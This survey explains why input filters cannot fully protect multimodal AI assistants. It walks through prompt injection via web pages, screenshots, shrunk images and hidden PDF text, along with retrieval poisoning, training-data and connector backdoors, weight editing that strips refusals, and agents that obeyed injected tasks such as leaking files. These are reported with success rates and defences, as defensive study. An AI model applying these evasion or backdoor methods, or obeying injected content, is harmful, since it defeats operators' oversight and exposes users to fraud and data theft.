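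*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way. Users can send programs to a language model, so no filter can correctly judge every input by what it would do. The researchers concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. A filter can also avoid the problem by rejecting any program it can't analyse, but it will then also reject many harmless ones.

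Glukhov and colleagues' second argument is about encryption. If a model can encrypt its answer and the user can decrypt it, a harmful answer can look like any other string. A filter that sees only the answer, and has no information about which codes the user can read, must then allow everything or nothing. They state that this rules out perfect output filters but does not prove the same for input filters.

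A third problem affects both kinds of filter. An attacker can split a forbidden task into harmless requests and send them in separate conversations. An employee might ask for a blank receipt template one day and help with matching a hotel's typeface on another, then assemble the forgery by hand. A filter that checks one request at a time would find nothing forbidden in either. The method is limited to people who already understand much of the task, because the attacker has to know how the pieces fit together.

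Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a result about input filters using a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. The puzzle's maker knows the two prime factors of n and can use them to take a shortcut.

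For example, take r = 2, n = 33 and t = 10. The solver needs ten squarings to get the answer, 16. The maker knows that 33 = 3 × 11, so they can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ with its remainder after dividing by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16. With large primes and a large t, the maker finishes almost immediately, while the solver has to work for as long as the maker chose.

An attacker can encrypt a harmful request using the answer to a puzzle as the key. Writing a prompt involves many arbitrary word choices, and the attacker uses them to encode the puzzle and the encrypted request. The result looks like an ordinary prompt. A model with enough computing time can recover the puzzle, solve it and read the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

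The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide one, and that the filter is much faster than the model. The last assumption fits common practice. One version of PromptGuard has 86 million parameters, while the models behind it can have hundreds of billions. Ball and colleagues argue that a company with a filter as powerful as the model might use the filter in place of the model, and would still have to make sure the filter was safe.

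The strongest assumption is that the model looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues prove only that such models exist, and they admit that their construction is contrived. Two further theorems assume that the model shares a secret with the attacker or publishes an encryption key, and the attack then defeats even filters more powerful than the model. No ordinary model does this by accident, but someone who tampers with a model could build it in.

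Another of their theorems covers filters that rewrite prompts. If a hidden message can survive a certain class of edits, a filter that makes only those edits can't reliably remove it. The equivalent question for an image is whether a hidden message survives compression or diffusion cleaning. An image can hold far more random-looking data than a sentence can, but most of that data sits in fine detail, which cleaning destroys.

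These results rule out a filter that is guaranteed to work for every model and every input, but they don't show that a particular filter fails often. Protection that doesn't depend on recognising harmful content also remains possible. Glukhov and colleagues suggest monitoring users, accepting only pre-approved forms of input, and limiting what untrusted inputs can affect. Nasr and colleagues left out another group of such defences, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside text, because an injection was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. These defences suit only some tasks, but paying invoices could be one of them. If the assistant can pay only accounts that an employee has already approved, a supplier can't redirect a payment to a new account, even if the invoice gets past the filter.

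## Attacks that arrive as input and still escape an input-side defence

Some attacks get past an input-side defence even though the attacker doesn't try to evade it. They may enter at a point that the defence doesn't cover, or in a file that the defence and the model read differently. Sometimes the defence receives everything the model does, but the harm isn't visible in any single input.

Suppose the invoice company installs a guard model that checks every file a clerk uploads and every request a clerk types. The dishonest supplier sends a PDF invoice for €1,900, hoping to collect €7,900. The supplier has several ways to get the extra charge past the guard model.

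### Data that never reaches the filter

In the simplest version, the invoice is harmless. It bills €1,900 and gives the address of the supplier's website for payment terms, so the guard model rightly passes it. The assistant then opens the website, where a page contains an instruction to pay €7,900. The search tool sends that page straight to the model without the guard model checking it.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principle of complete mediation for shared computers, which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. The rule applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal use. For the invoice assistant, the equivalent rule is that the defence g must check all outside data each time it enters the model's context, including web pages, screenshots, search results, tool outputs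 and stored notes.

Complete mediation gives a guard model a chance to catch every attack but doesn't make it better at recognising one. The model estimates whether content is harmful and may be wrong, whereas the check that Saltzer and Schroeder describe determines whether a known user has permission, which has a definite answer.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advise scepticism about reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because someone's authority may change afterwards. Stored memory creates a similar problem. Suppose the assistant reads the supplier's website and saves a note about payment terms that includes the instruction. Months later it retrieves the note for another invoice, and the model reads the instruction again. Checking the note only when the assistant saves it may not be enough, because the company may since have connected the assistant to a payment tool, which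 makes a previously harmless sentence dangerous.

Screenshots bypass an upload filter in the same way. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases built around copies of shopping, travel, news, chat and email sites. In each case, the user asked for something ordinary, such as finding the cheapest pair of glasses, and the agent encountered a pop-up, message or email containing a different task, such as sending a private file to a stranger. The attack succeeded if at least two of three judging models classified that second task as completed. The benchmark tested browser-use agents, which worked only through websites, and computer-use agents, which could also handle local files and run commands.

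| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4% | 12% | 0% | 51% | 45% |
| Computer-use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 32% | 37% | 17% | 46% | 37% |
| Browser-use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 98% | 97% | 17% | 37% |
| Browser-use, GPT-5 | 97% | 84% | 97% | 77% | 50% |

A filter on the user's requests would have received only harmless text in every case. Adding a warning to the system prompt made no significant difference overall. Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's built-in defences for the lower rates in the computer-use rows, but the two kinds of agent ran different test cases, which may explain some of the gap. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current agents.

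A company can defend more of these entry points. Pictionary, the defence that turns outside text into images, processes uploaded documents and every tool output, because the software generally can't identify which outputs an attacker has influenced. Zhang and colleagues tested it against two automated attacks that adapted to it and against seven experts who spent 144 hours trying to beat it. On AgentDojo, the worst-case attack success rate fell from 97.6% to 9.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83.3% to 31.0% on GPT-5.4 mini. This improvement doesn't extend to screenshots, which are already images.

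### Poisoned pictures in a searchable store

Many assistants search a store of documents or pictures and add the best matches to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who can add an item to the store can influence later answers, including answers to strangers' questions.

Suppose the invoice company keeps photographs of deliveries so that the assistant can compare them with invoices. The supplier bills €7,900 for chairs, delivers too few, and submits a photograph edited to show the full number. The photograph misrepresents the delivery but contains no instructions or offensive content.

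In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack on 1,260 questions. For each question, they had an image-editing model change the relevant detail in a picture that supported the right answer, then added the edited picture to a store of up to 30,000 others. An attack succeeded if the search returned the edited picture first and the model answering the question gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer. With the largest stores, 40% to 65% of attacks succeeded, depending on the answering model and the search method.

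The attack exploits a difference between describing a picture and answering a question about it. Some stores index each picture by a short automatic caption, which usually describes the main subject and omits small details. A picture of a rooster with the wrong number of toes gets a caption about a rooster. When a user asks how many toes a rooster has, the question directs the model to the altered foot.

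Checking pictures as they entered the store didn't help much. In a sample of 180 edited pictures, a forgery detector blocked 3.9% and a caption check blocked 22.8%. Giving the model three search results instead of one lowered its rate of wrong answers only from 70.6% to 63.1%. Even when models had answered a question correctly without a picture, the edited picture led them to the wrong answer 62% of the time.

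The stores in these tests held everyday photographs from public collections, so an edited picture of a rare bird may have competed with few genuine entries. *MM-PoisonRAG* (2025) measured that competition directly, using poisoned entries that included text. When the attacker had access to the search model, the poisoned entry came first for 88.8% of questions on one benchmark and the genuine entry for 8.8%. *FAIRP* (2026) reports average success rates of 89% to 91% with altered images alone, although it counts any wrong answer as a success and excludes some questions as ineligible.

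An attacker can also leave the picture unchanged and add a false caption. In *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026), the attacker adds one such caption per question, and on one benchmark these captions appeared in the search results for more than 35% of questions with every search model tested. A filter that checks only pictures would miss this attack, and one that checks only captions would miss most of the edited pictures in the *Vis-Poison* tests. Even a filter that checks both needs independent evidence, such as a signed delivery note, to tell a false photograph of chairs from a true one.

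### Images that change when software shrinks them

Suppose the company now checks everything that enters the model's context. The supplier sends a large photo of an invoice, and the guard model scans the full-size image and detects only an ordinary bill. The company's software then shrinks the image for the model, which reveals a line of text that was unreadable in the original.

Image-shrinking software calculates each new pixel from a few old ones. If it reduces an image to a quarter of its width and height, every block of 16 pixels becomes one. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each block and discards the other 15. An attacker who controls the kept pixels can determine the whole small image while leaving about 94% of the original unchanged. Other methods average several pixels but weight some much more heavily, so they can have a similar weakness.

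*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how the security company Trail of Bits used an image-scaling attack against several commercial products, including Google Assistant on an Android phone and the Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, an uploaded image made the assistant send the user's calendar data to the attacker. This depended on a configuration that let the assistant use a connected tool without asking the user. Another product, Vertex AI Studio, displayed the original image, so even a careful user would not have seen the scaled version that the model received.

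The risk depends on how much the software shrinks the image. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) made 300 images of 512 × 512 pixels with text hidden in patterns such as leaves and woven cloth. They counted an attack as successful when a model failed to report the text in the original but reported it in the smaller version. The average success rate across four commercial models was 59% for images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, 18% at 128 × 128 and 6% at 336 × 336.

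This attack is unlikely to work on our assistant, because few companies would shrink an invoice to 64 × 64 pixels, where nobody could read the total. The Trail of Bits method, in which the attacker tailors the image to one product's image-shrinking software, could still work. *Chameleon* (2025) reports 87% to 91% success for another scaling attack, which refines the image using the model's responses. It needs about 12 to 16 calls on average, so a limit on queries would do little against it.

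An agent can also read a hidden instruction without acting on it. When Zhao and colleagues put their images on web pages, an agent based on Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in 68% of runs but took a related malicious action in only 4%, compared with 2.3% in baseline runs.

The company can fix the mismatch by placing g after the last step that changes the image. The guard model then receives the small version, where the instruction is readable, and only has to recognise it. A company that rents a model may not control the last step, because the provider may shrink the image again. The company can avoid this by sending images at a size the provider doesn't change. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users exactly what the model receives. It also recommends requiring the user's confirmation before text in an image can start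 a sensitive action.

Zhao and colleagues found that general-purpose cleaning made almost no difference. They tried five transformations, including compression, blurring and random masking, on a separate set of 100 images. The attack succeeded 68% of the time with no defence and between 67% and 69% of the time with each transformation. A likely reason is that the hidden text lies in the coarse structure of the image, which cleaning is designed to preserve.

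A detector called ScaleGuard worked better. It compares the full-size image with nine smaller versions and blocks the image if text appears consistently only in the smaller ones. It cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 24%, and from 42.5% to 15% against attackers who had trained on images that evaded it. ScaleGuard blocked none of 70 clean images, but that is weak evidence about false alarms, because a detector that wrongly blocked 4% of clean images would have about a 6% chance of passing all 70.

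### PDF text that isn't on the page

A PDF can contain both instructions for drawing a page and separate text for searching, copying and screen readers. The PDF standard doesn't require the two to match. Our supplier could send a PDF that shows €1,900 on the page but has €7,900 in the text. If the assistant's model receives the text while the guard model and the clerk see only the drawn page, both will miss the fraud.

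*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, November 2026) describes a small experiment with a maths quiz. Two PDFs showed the same printed page of five questions and an optional challenge, but the second also contained invisible text, including a sixth question. Howard asked Claude and OpenAI's Codex for complete answers without mentioning the hidden text. Both assistants solved the hidden question in the second PDF, and neither added a question to the first.

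Both assistants accepted the hidden sixth question, which looked like part of the task, although they pointed out that it wasn't on the printed page. They didn't comply with an odd hidden request for a cryptographic signature. Howard ran each quiz once with each assistant, so the result shows that assistants can accept a hidden addition but not how often they do. A guard model that read the extracted text would have had no reason to block the question, because a quadratic equation is harmless.

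Mismatches between the page and the text are common in commercial services. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, constructed 25 kinds and tested them on seven services that accept PDFs. Every service was exposed to at least 12, and one to 21. Some mismatches involve no hidden text. For example, a file can store two columns in a different order from the one a person would read, which could attach a price to the wrong item on an invoice.

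The exposure depended more on the software that prepared the file than on the model. One company's website and API could give the same model different versions of the same PDF. In one web service, text extraction seemed to affect only longer documents, so testing it with a one-page invoice could lead to the wrong conclusion about a twenty-page one.

Filtering text after extracting it from a PDF solves only part of the problem, because extraction can discard the evidence that the text was hidden, such as its position off the page or its white colour. In the *CrackedPDFs* benchmark, PromptGuard received only the extracted text and missed many of the hidden instructions. A detector that used both the file's structure and its text correctly classified 95.9% of 1,946 PDFs, half of them with hidden instructions and half matched harmless files. All the files were generated for the benchmark, and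 *CrackedPDFs* cautions that the result doesn't show how the detector would perform on real documents.

Moving the filter to the final version therefore repairs some mismatches better than others.

| What the supplier sends | Effect of filtering the final version | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| An image in which an instruction appears after shrinking | The guard model can read the instruction | A guard model that recognises it |
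| A PDF with an invisible instruction | The guard model can read the instruction but may not know it was hidden | A comparison with the visible page |
| A PDF with €1,900 on the page and €7,900 in the text | None, because €7,900 is an ordinary total | A comparison with the visible page |

A simpler fix is for the company to turn each PDF page into an image and send only the image to the model. If the company also needs text, it can extract it from the image. The clerk, the guard model and the assistant's model then all start from the visible page. The supplier can still print an instruction on the page, but a clerk at least has a chance of noticing it.

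### Harm that no single input shows

The company now checks everything in the form the model receives. In March the supplier sends an honest invoice for €6,000, and the company pays it. In April the supplier sends the €1,900 invoice and bills the March delivery again for €6,000 under a new invoice number. The company pays €7,900 although it owes only €1,900.

Nothing in the April bill is suspicious on its own. If the inputs so far are (x₁, q₁), (x₂, q₂), …, (x_t, q_t), a filter that examines only (x_t, q_t) must return the same result for the April bill whether or not the March invoice exists. It can stop the fraud only by also blocking an honest bill with the same contents. Accounts departments catch this kind of fraud by comparing each invoice with earlier payments and deliveries, and the assistant needs the same records.

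Attackers can also split a harmful request between an image and text, as when an employee uploads a genuine receipt and types a request to give it a later date. *Joint analysis* examines the image and text together, which helps only if the filter can understand both. In tests on GPT-4o by Jia and colleagues, the guard model Llama Guard 4 stopped most split requests, but almost none of the attacks that disguised the request and had GPT-4o decode it.

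Joint analysis also helps with content from outsiders, because an agent is often more likely to attempt an injected task that resembles the user's own. Cao and colleagues gave an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro two different jobs in an inbox that contained malicious emails. The agent attempted the injected task in 97% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, and in 17% when the user asked for a summary. A filter that checks an email alone can't distinguish the two jobs, but one that also checks the user's request could apply stricter rules when the agent can send messages.

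An attacker can also spread a request over several turns of a conversation. A *conversation-level check* examines all the turns so far before allowing the next answer. It can catch an employee who creates a forged receipt through a series of harmless-looking requests, unless the employee starts a new conversation for each step or asks a colleague to make one of the requests.

Glukhov and colleagues call the general version of this attacker an *inferential adversary*. It infers forbidden information from answers the model is allowed to give, whereas a jailbreaker tries to make the model state that information directly. A model that refuses every forbidden request may therefore still reveal the information.

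Our supplier could discover a secret payment limit using only honest invoices. Suppose the assistant immediately pays invoices up to a limit somewhere between €0 and €10,000, and sends larger ones to a clerk. The supplier can tell from the delay whether an invoice is above the limit. If each amount is in the middle of the remaining range, ten invoices narrow the range by a factor of 1,024, to about €10. Real prices would restrict the choice of amounts, but every invoice could be genuine. The supplier learns how much it can overcharge without a clerk checking the invoice, and a filter that looks for malicious content would not detect the attack because the invoices contain none.

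*Account monitoring* looks for patterns across a person's conversations and files, and can extend to groups of accounts. It could reveal that one supplier's invoices keep approaching the limit. It also picks up more innocent coincidences. A thousand requests form about 500,000 pairs. If each harmless pair has a 1 in 100,000 chance of looking suspicious, the company should expect about five false alarms. Ten times as many requests would form about 50 million pairs and produce about 500 false alarms, a hundredfold increase.

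### Copying a model through ordinary questions

Distillation trains one model on another's answers, and the harm may not show in any question. Libon and colleagues, for example, used school maths problems in their experiments. A pupil who wants help and a company copying the model can send exactly the same words, and no check on x or q can detect what they do with the answers afterwards.

Providers therefore look at volume and coordination. The three companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude used about 24,000 accounts. Limiting each account to a tenth of the queries these accounts averaged would have forced the companies to open about 240,000 accounts, but would also have blocked many ordinary customers. Providers can instead search for accounts that appear to work together, but attackers adapt to this too. According to Libon and colleagues, OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek sent its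 queries through third-party services that disguised where they came from.

Other defences against copying act on the answers. Some providers show only a summary of the model's reasoning, because the full version is better training material. A provider can also add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the text that doesn't prevent copying but may later reveal that someone trained a model on it.

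Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which showed that Anthropic's interface sometimes added descriptions of invented tools to the system prompt. They class this as a defence that alters outputs, since it presumably makes the answers less useful for training. It also fits the definition of an input-side defence, because it changes q before the model runs and leaves the weights alone.

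### Which of these checks are input-side defences

An input-side defence has to act before the model does, but it can examine more than one file or message, so some of the wider checks still count as input-side defences.

| Check | What it examines | Input-side defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint analysis | The image, the request and any outside content together | Yes |
| Conversation-level check | Every turn so far, including the model's earlier answers | Yes, if it runs before the next answer |
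| Account monitoring | Activity over days or months | Usually not, because it works from logs after the model has answered |
| Monitoring across accounts | Timing, volume and other links between accounts | Usually not, for the same reason |

A conversation-level check can examine the model's earlier answers and still work on the input side, because those answers form part of the next input. But it can't retract answers the model has already given. If an employee splits a forbidden task into four parts and the check detects the task only at the fourth, the employee already has the first three. The check protects best when the employee can't easily complete the last part alone.

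Monitoring can support an input-side defence even when it isn't one. If monitoring flags an account, g can block that account's next request or send it to a person. Libon and colleagues put rate limits and monitoring for coordinated activity in a separate group of system-level defences, which operate outside the model and don't depend on any individual output. This matters when a company buys a filter, because a product that receives one request at a time can't detect a pattern across 24,000 accounts, however accurate it is on each request.

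## Attacks that do not depend on the input path

Every input-side defence, however much it examines, relies on the model and software behind it working as the company expects. We can write the defended system as

y = F(g(x, q); θ, s)

where θ is the model's weights and s the settings for generating text, such as randomness. The defence g acts only on x and q. An attacker who changes θ or s, or breaks into the software that runs the model, may have nothing to get past g.

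### Poisoned training data

An attacker can influence θ without access to the model by planting examples in its training data. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration on multimodal models in *Shadowcast*. In one experiment, they tried to make a model mistake a car's check-engine light for its low-fuel light. They took pictures of low-fuel lights with accurate captions and changed each colour value by at most 8/255, so that an encoder gave the pictures nearly the same feature vectors as check-engine lights. A person inspecting this data sees a fuel light with the right caption. The model learns to connect the features of an engine light with the words "low fuel", and later gives that answer about ordinary photographs of engine lights.

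The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 50 such examples mixed with 3,500 clean ones. The model then misidentified the engine light in over 80% of new photographs. In a similar experiment, it named Joe Biden in over 95% of photographs of Donald Trump. Its scores on two ordinary benchmarks hardly changed. The attack still worked in three of four tasks when all the training images were compressed as JPEGs, but the study tested no defence designed specifically against poisoning. The dataset was small, so 50 examples might have much less effect in a larger one.

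An input-side defence can't help here, because the user uploads an unaltered photograph. The company has to check where its training data came from and test the finished model on examples that outsiders couldn't influence. The test reveals the problem only if it includes the subject the attacker chose. A company that fine-tunes its assistant on old invoices, for instance, should test it on each large supplier's invoices separately.

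### A backdoor in the connector

An attacker can also publish a tampered part for others to build into their models. In the attack Wang and colleagues tested, the victim gets a clean encoder and language model from official sources and downloads only the connector C from the attacker.

The researchers poisoned the connector, C, by training it on a single image, recording or text, 49 altered copies of it, and 450 clean examples. They trained C so that the first 50 made the model output a fixed, harmless sentence, while the clean examples produced nearly the same vectors as before. This created a small region in C's output space that triggers the sentence. To activate the backdoor, the attacker takes an ordinary input and uses gradients to alter it until C maps it into that region. Images, audio and text share this space, so an attacker who poisoned C with a picture can activate the backdoor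 with sound.

The table shows how often the model produced the exact sentence.

| Model | Poisoned with | Activated by image | Activated by audio | Activated by text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | Image | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| PandaGPT | Audio | 74.5% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| PandaGPT | Text | 92.5% | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| NExT-GPT | Image | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| NExT-GPT | Audio | 96.0% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
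| NExT-GPT | Text | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| ChatBridge | Image | 100% | 61.0% | – |
| ChatBridge | Audio | 89.0% | 100% | – |

On PandaGPT and NExT-GPT, the attack's success rate reached 99.9% when the attacker used the same modality for poisoning and activation. Across modalities, it exceeded 95% in nine of the 14 combinations.

The image results are the most realistic. For text, the researchers changed the encoder's vectors rather than the words, so nobody could type the attack. For audio, they changed features computed from a recording, so an attacker would still have to produce a recording with those features. The image results in the table come from changes of up to 32/255, an eighth of the brightness range, which a person might well notice. With a limit of 8/255, images activated PandaGPT's image-poisoned connector 92.5% of the time but its audio-poisoned connector only 1.5%.

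The backdoor also adds less than these rates suggest, because gradient attacks on PandaGPT with a clean connector still produced the sentence from 81.5% of images and 98.5% of audio inputs. The backdoor's main practical advantage may be that the attacker can prepare each input using only E and C, without running the much larger language model.

The victim would struggle to discover the backdoor in normal use. No clean input produced the sentence, and caption quality barely changed. The poisoned weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 to the clean weights, and a victim who downloaded only the poisoned version could not make that comparison.

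Activation still requires an altered file, so an input-side defence has some chance of stopping it. Wang and colleagues tested three simple ways to clean the images. The last column below shows the loss on SPICE, which measures whether captions name the right objects, attributes and relations.

| Cleaning | Attack success | Success when the attacker plans for the cleaning | Loss in caption score |
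|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0% | 93.0% | 3% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 0% | 82.5% | 3% |
| Slight blur | 29.5% | 98.0% | 3% |
| Strong blur | 0% | 97.0% | 8% |
| 64 levels per colour | 98.9% | 99.0% | 4% |
| 16 levels per colour | 0% | 99.0% | 2% |

On these figures, cleaning makes captions only modestly worse, although Wang and colleagues call the trade-off unfavourable. It would probably do more harm on invoices, where fine print matters. The larger problem is that an attacker who knows the cleaning method can restore most of the attack's success rate.

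Repairing the connector didn't work well either. After 20 rounds of training on clean data, attacks using altered images still succeeded 81% of the time, and those using audio or text succeeded over 99% of the time. Removing 40% of the connector's units cut the success rate to between 4% and 25%, but lowered the caption score by 11%.

Checking where components come from is the control that addresses the cause. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend signed files, which show who published a component and whether anyone has changed it since. However, a signature doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker, as in this experiment. A company could instead train its own connector. In LLaVA-1.5 the connector has about 21 million parameters, under 1% of the language model's size, although its developers trained it on hundreds of thousands of examples.

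### Triggers that look like ordinary content

Input-side defences only partly cover the connector backdoor and other backdoors that respond to a hidden mark. *FreqDoor* (2026) describes one whose trigger is a barely visible change to the image. If g destroys the trigger, the model answers normally, but the backdoor remains in the weights and the next file may carry a trigger that survives g.

Even this partial protection disappears when the trigger is something ordinary in the picture. In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models to insert a chosen phrase whenever a picture clearly showed a certain thing, such as a dog, by adding the phrase to the training captions of such pictures. On three sets of photographs, a LLaVA model inserted the phrase in 96% to 100% of the cases where it was meant to. Cleaning the images with an autoencoder,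 a network that compresses and rebuilds them, stopped the backdoors with pixel triggers but not this one.

Given a picture of a dog, a working autoencoder returns a picture of a dog. The picture contains nothing malicious, and a clean model would describe it correctly. If someone had trained our assistant to approve every invoice for office chairs, the input-side defence g could prevent this only by blocking all invoices for chairs.

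Shen and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls both the training data and the training process. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) reports planting a meaning-based trigger through poisoned data alone, so an attacker may not need to control the training process. On the largest dataset in Shen's study, the backdoor lowered one measure of caption quality from 137.8 to 118.0, which a buyer might notice if they had a clean model for comparison.

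A company can limit the damage without finding the backdoor. Software outside the model can compare each payment with the purchase order and block any payment above the agreed amount. This works whether the assistant made a mistake, followed an injected instruction or contained a backdoor. But it requires reliable company records, and it can't detect a misleading summary of a contract.

### Testing a downloaded model

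A buyer who can't inspect a model's training might try to expose any backdoor through the model's outputs. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested a simple way to do this, giving a model an ordinary prompt and then using each answer as the next prompt for up to ten steps. The conversation tends to drift towards the fine-tuning material, which may include the trigger.

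The method found backdoors in five of six text models, with two false alarms. Only 23 of 120 starting prompts led to a backdoor, so a tester needs to try several. Repeating the same prompt exposed a backdoor in only one of 120 cases.

A clean result doesn't show that a model is safe, because the method missed one of the six models entirely. The planted backdoors also produced obviously malicious text, whereas a backdoor that approves an invoice would produce a normal-looking answer. The tests used text models, so they don't show whether such a conversation could reach a trigger that exists only in images.

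### Running a model without its filter

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out g. This helps the employee, who wants a forged document and can get one from any copy of the model. It doesn't help a supplier who wants the company to make a payment, because the company's filter still protects the company's copy.

The downloaded model may still refuse, but its user can change that too. One method, called abliteration, edits the weights to weaken the internal signals that lead to refusals. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that this takes a few hundred prompts and a single graphics processor, with no retraining.

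Young tested whether newer models resist this editing better, using five pairs of older and newer open models and 972 harmful requests. After the established editing methods, the newer model's refusal rate in each pair was between 1 percentage point lower and 37 points higher than the older model's. After a newer method, it was between 26 points lower and 34 points higher. Some newer models were therefore harder to edit, but there was no general trend. Some of the models also accept images, but Young tested them only with text.

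Fine-tuning can remove refusals in multimodal models even when the training data is harmless. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three audio models on ordinary spoken questions and answers. One of them, Kimi-Audio, gave harmful answers to 4.6% of the spoken requests in one test before fine-tuning, and to 87.1% after fine-tuning on a quarter of one dataset.

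The study's worst result, 87.1%, came from fine-tuning on the quarter of examples whose wording was closest to harmful requests. With a random quarter, the rate was 5.4%. The 87.1% was also measured on just one set of harmful requests, and on another the same model's rate rose from 14% to 26%. An attacker trying to remove refusals can choose the worst examples, though, so the 87.1% figure is the relevant one for a deliberate attack. Fine-tuning left the audio encoder unchanged, and the researchers' analysis suggests that the model still recognised harmful requests but no longer refused them.

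In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) measured the overall harmfulness of a vision-language model's answers after fine-tuning, not only its refusals. They trained Gemma3-4B for one pass on 1,500 examples of racist answers to questions about faces, then asked it about unrelated everyday pictures. Another model scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 100. The average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7. When only 10% of the training examples were harmful, it reached 39.1, but the paper gives the same figure for a different experiment, so one of the two may be an error.

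Developers can try to make refusals harder to remove before they release the weights. Young cites a defence that plants misleading internal signals, which cut one editing tool's success rate on a Llama 3 model from 88.7% to 18%. But a defence against one method may fail against another. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that editing the weights raised attack success three- to fivefold in tests that included a model protected against harmful retraining. Developers can't recall downloaded copies, so each release also has to withstand methods developed after it.

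### Safety loss through a fine-tuning service

A customer of a fine-tuning service also changes θ, but the provider decides which filters run in front of the model, and can inspect the training examples and test the fine-tuned model before anyone uses it. The customer can't switch these controls off, unlike someone who has downloaded the model.

A provider who inspects fine-tuning data for harmful examples can still miss an attack. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on ten harmless question–answer pairs can undo a text model's refusals. Roh and colleagues show that this can also happen by accident, when a customer fine-tunes a model only to get better answers about their own recordings.

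Roh and colleagues found two measures that brought the rate of harmful answers close to zero: training on the examples furthest from harmful requests, and adding a written safety instruction when the model is in use. The instruction is an input-side defence, so a defence of this kind can sometimes make up for damage to the weights, but only while the operator controls the prompt and the model still follows the instruction.

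The main control is to repeat the safety tests after every round of fine-tuning, using the kinds of input the model will receive. Gulati and Raval's most heavily tested model scored 70.7 on questions about pictures but 41.2 on text-only questions, so a text-only test would have missed much of the damage. They also sampled three answers to each question and kept the worst, because a single answer can easily make a model look safer than it is.

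Companies should repeat these tests on their guard models too. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning raised the success rate of attacks on WildGuard, a guard model for text, from 9.2% to 17.1%. The rate for malware and hacking rose from 10% to 40%, but judging by the percentages, that category had only about ten prompts. If the invoice company adapts its guard model to accounting documents, it could weaken g while trying to improve it.

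### Generation settings and prefilled answers

The settings s can change an answer while x, q and the weights stay the same. With randomness switched on, a model may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026), a study of models that adapt their weights to each prompt, therefore samples ten answers per request and also reports how often at least one is harmful.

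If a user sends the same request ten times, an input filter that passes it once will normally pass it every time. The operator can keep the settings fixed, limit how many answers a user may request, and check each answer before showing it. But checking ten answers creates ten chances for a mistake, so an error rate that is low for a single answer may still be too high.

A prefill is an opening that the caller writes for the model's answer, and it bypasses g if g checks only the image and the request. Prefills seem to be a fairly weak attack on their own. In the tests of protected open-weight models, the largest increase in attack success from prefills alone was less than ten percentage points, and adding prefills to edited weights could raise success by a similar amount. The operator can disable prefills or have g check them too, but neither control applies when someone runs the model at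 home.

### Private data in answers

An answer can reveal private data even when the request is innocent. For example, a clerk might ask what the company paid a supplier last year, and the assistant might find the figure in a file that the clerk isn't allowed to open. The question contains nothing for g to block.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang stress that the right protection depends on where the data is. Training a model to memorise less doesn't help if its search tool can open too many files. Restricting access to files doesn't protect a password in the system prompt. They advise developers to assume that users can recover the prompt, and to keep secrets out of it.

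For the clerk's question, the assistant should search with the clerk's permissions instead of its own. This prevents the leak however the question is worded, provided the company keeps its permissions accurate. Permissions don't protect data in the model's weights. If the company fine-tunes the model on old invoices, the model may memorise account numbers, especially in rare or repeated text. The company can remove the numbers before training and check answers for anything that looks like an account number. That check works best on accidental leaks, because someone who wants the number can ask the model to disguise it.

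### Flaws in the software that opens files

A file that exploits a mistake in the decoding software can do its damage before the model runs.

*CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a vulnerability in vLLM, an open-source program that companies use to run language models. When vLLM received an invalid image, it returned an error message that revealed an address in the server's memory. Computers place a program's data at random addresses so that intruders can't predict where it is, and this leak cut the number of possibilities from four billion to about eight. An attacker could combine the leak with a flaw in the software that decodes JPEG 2000 images and run their own code on the server.

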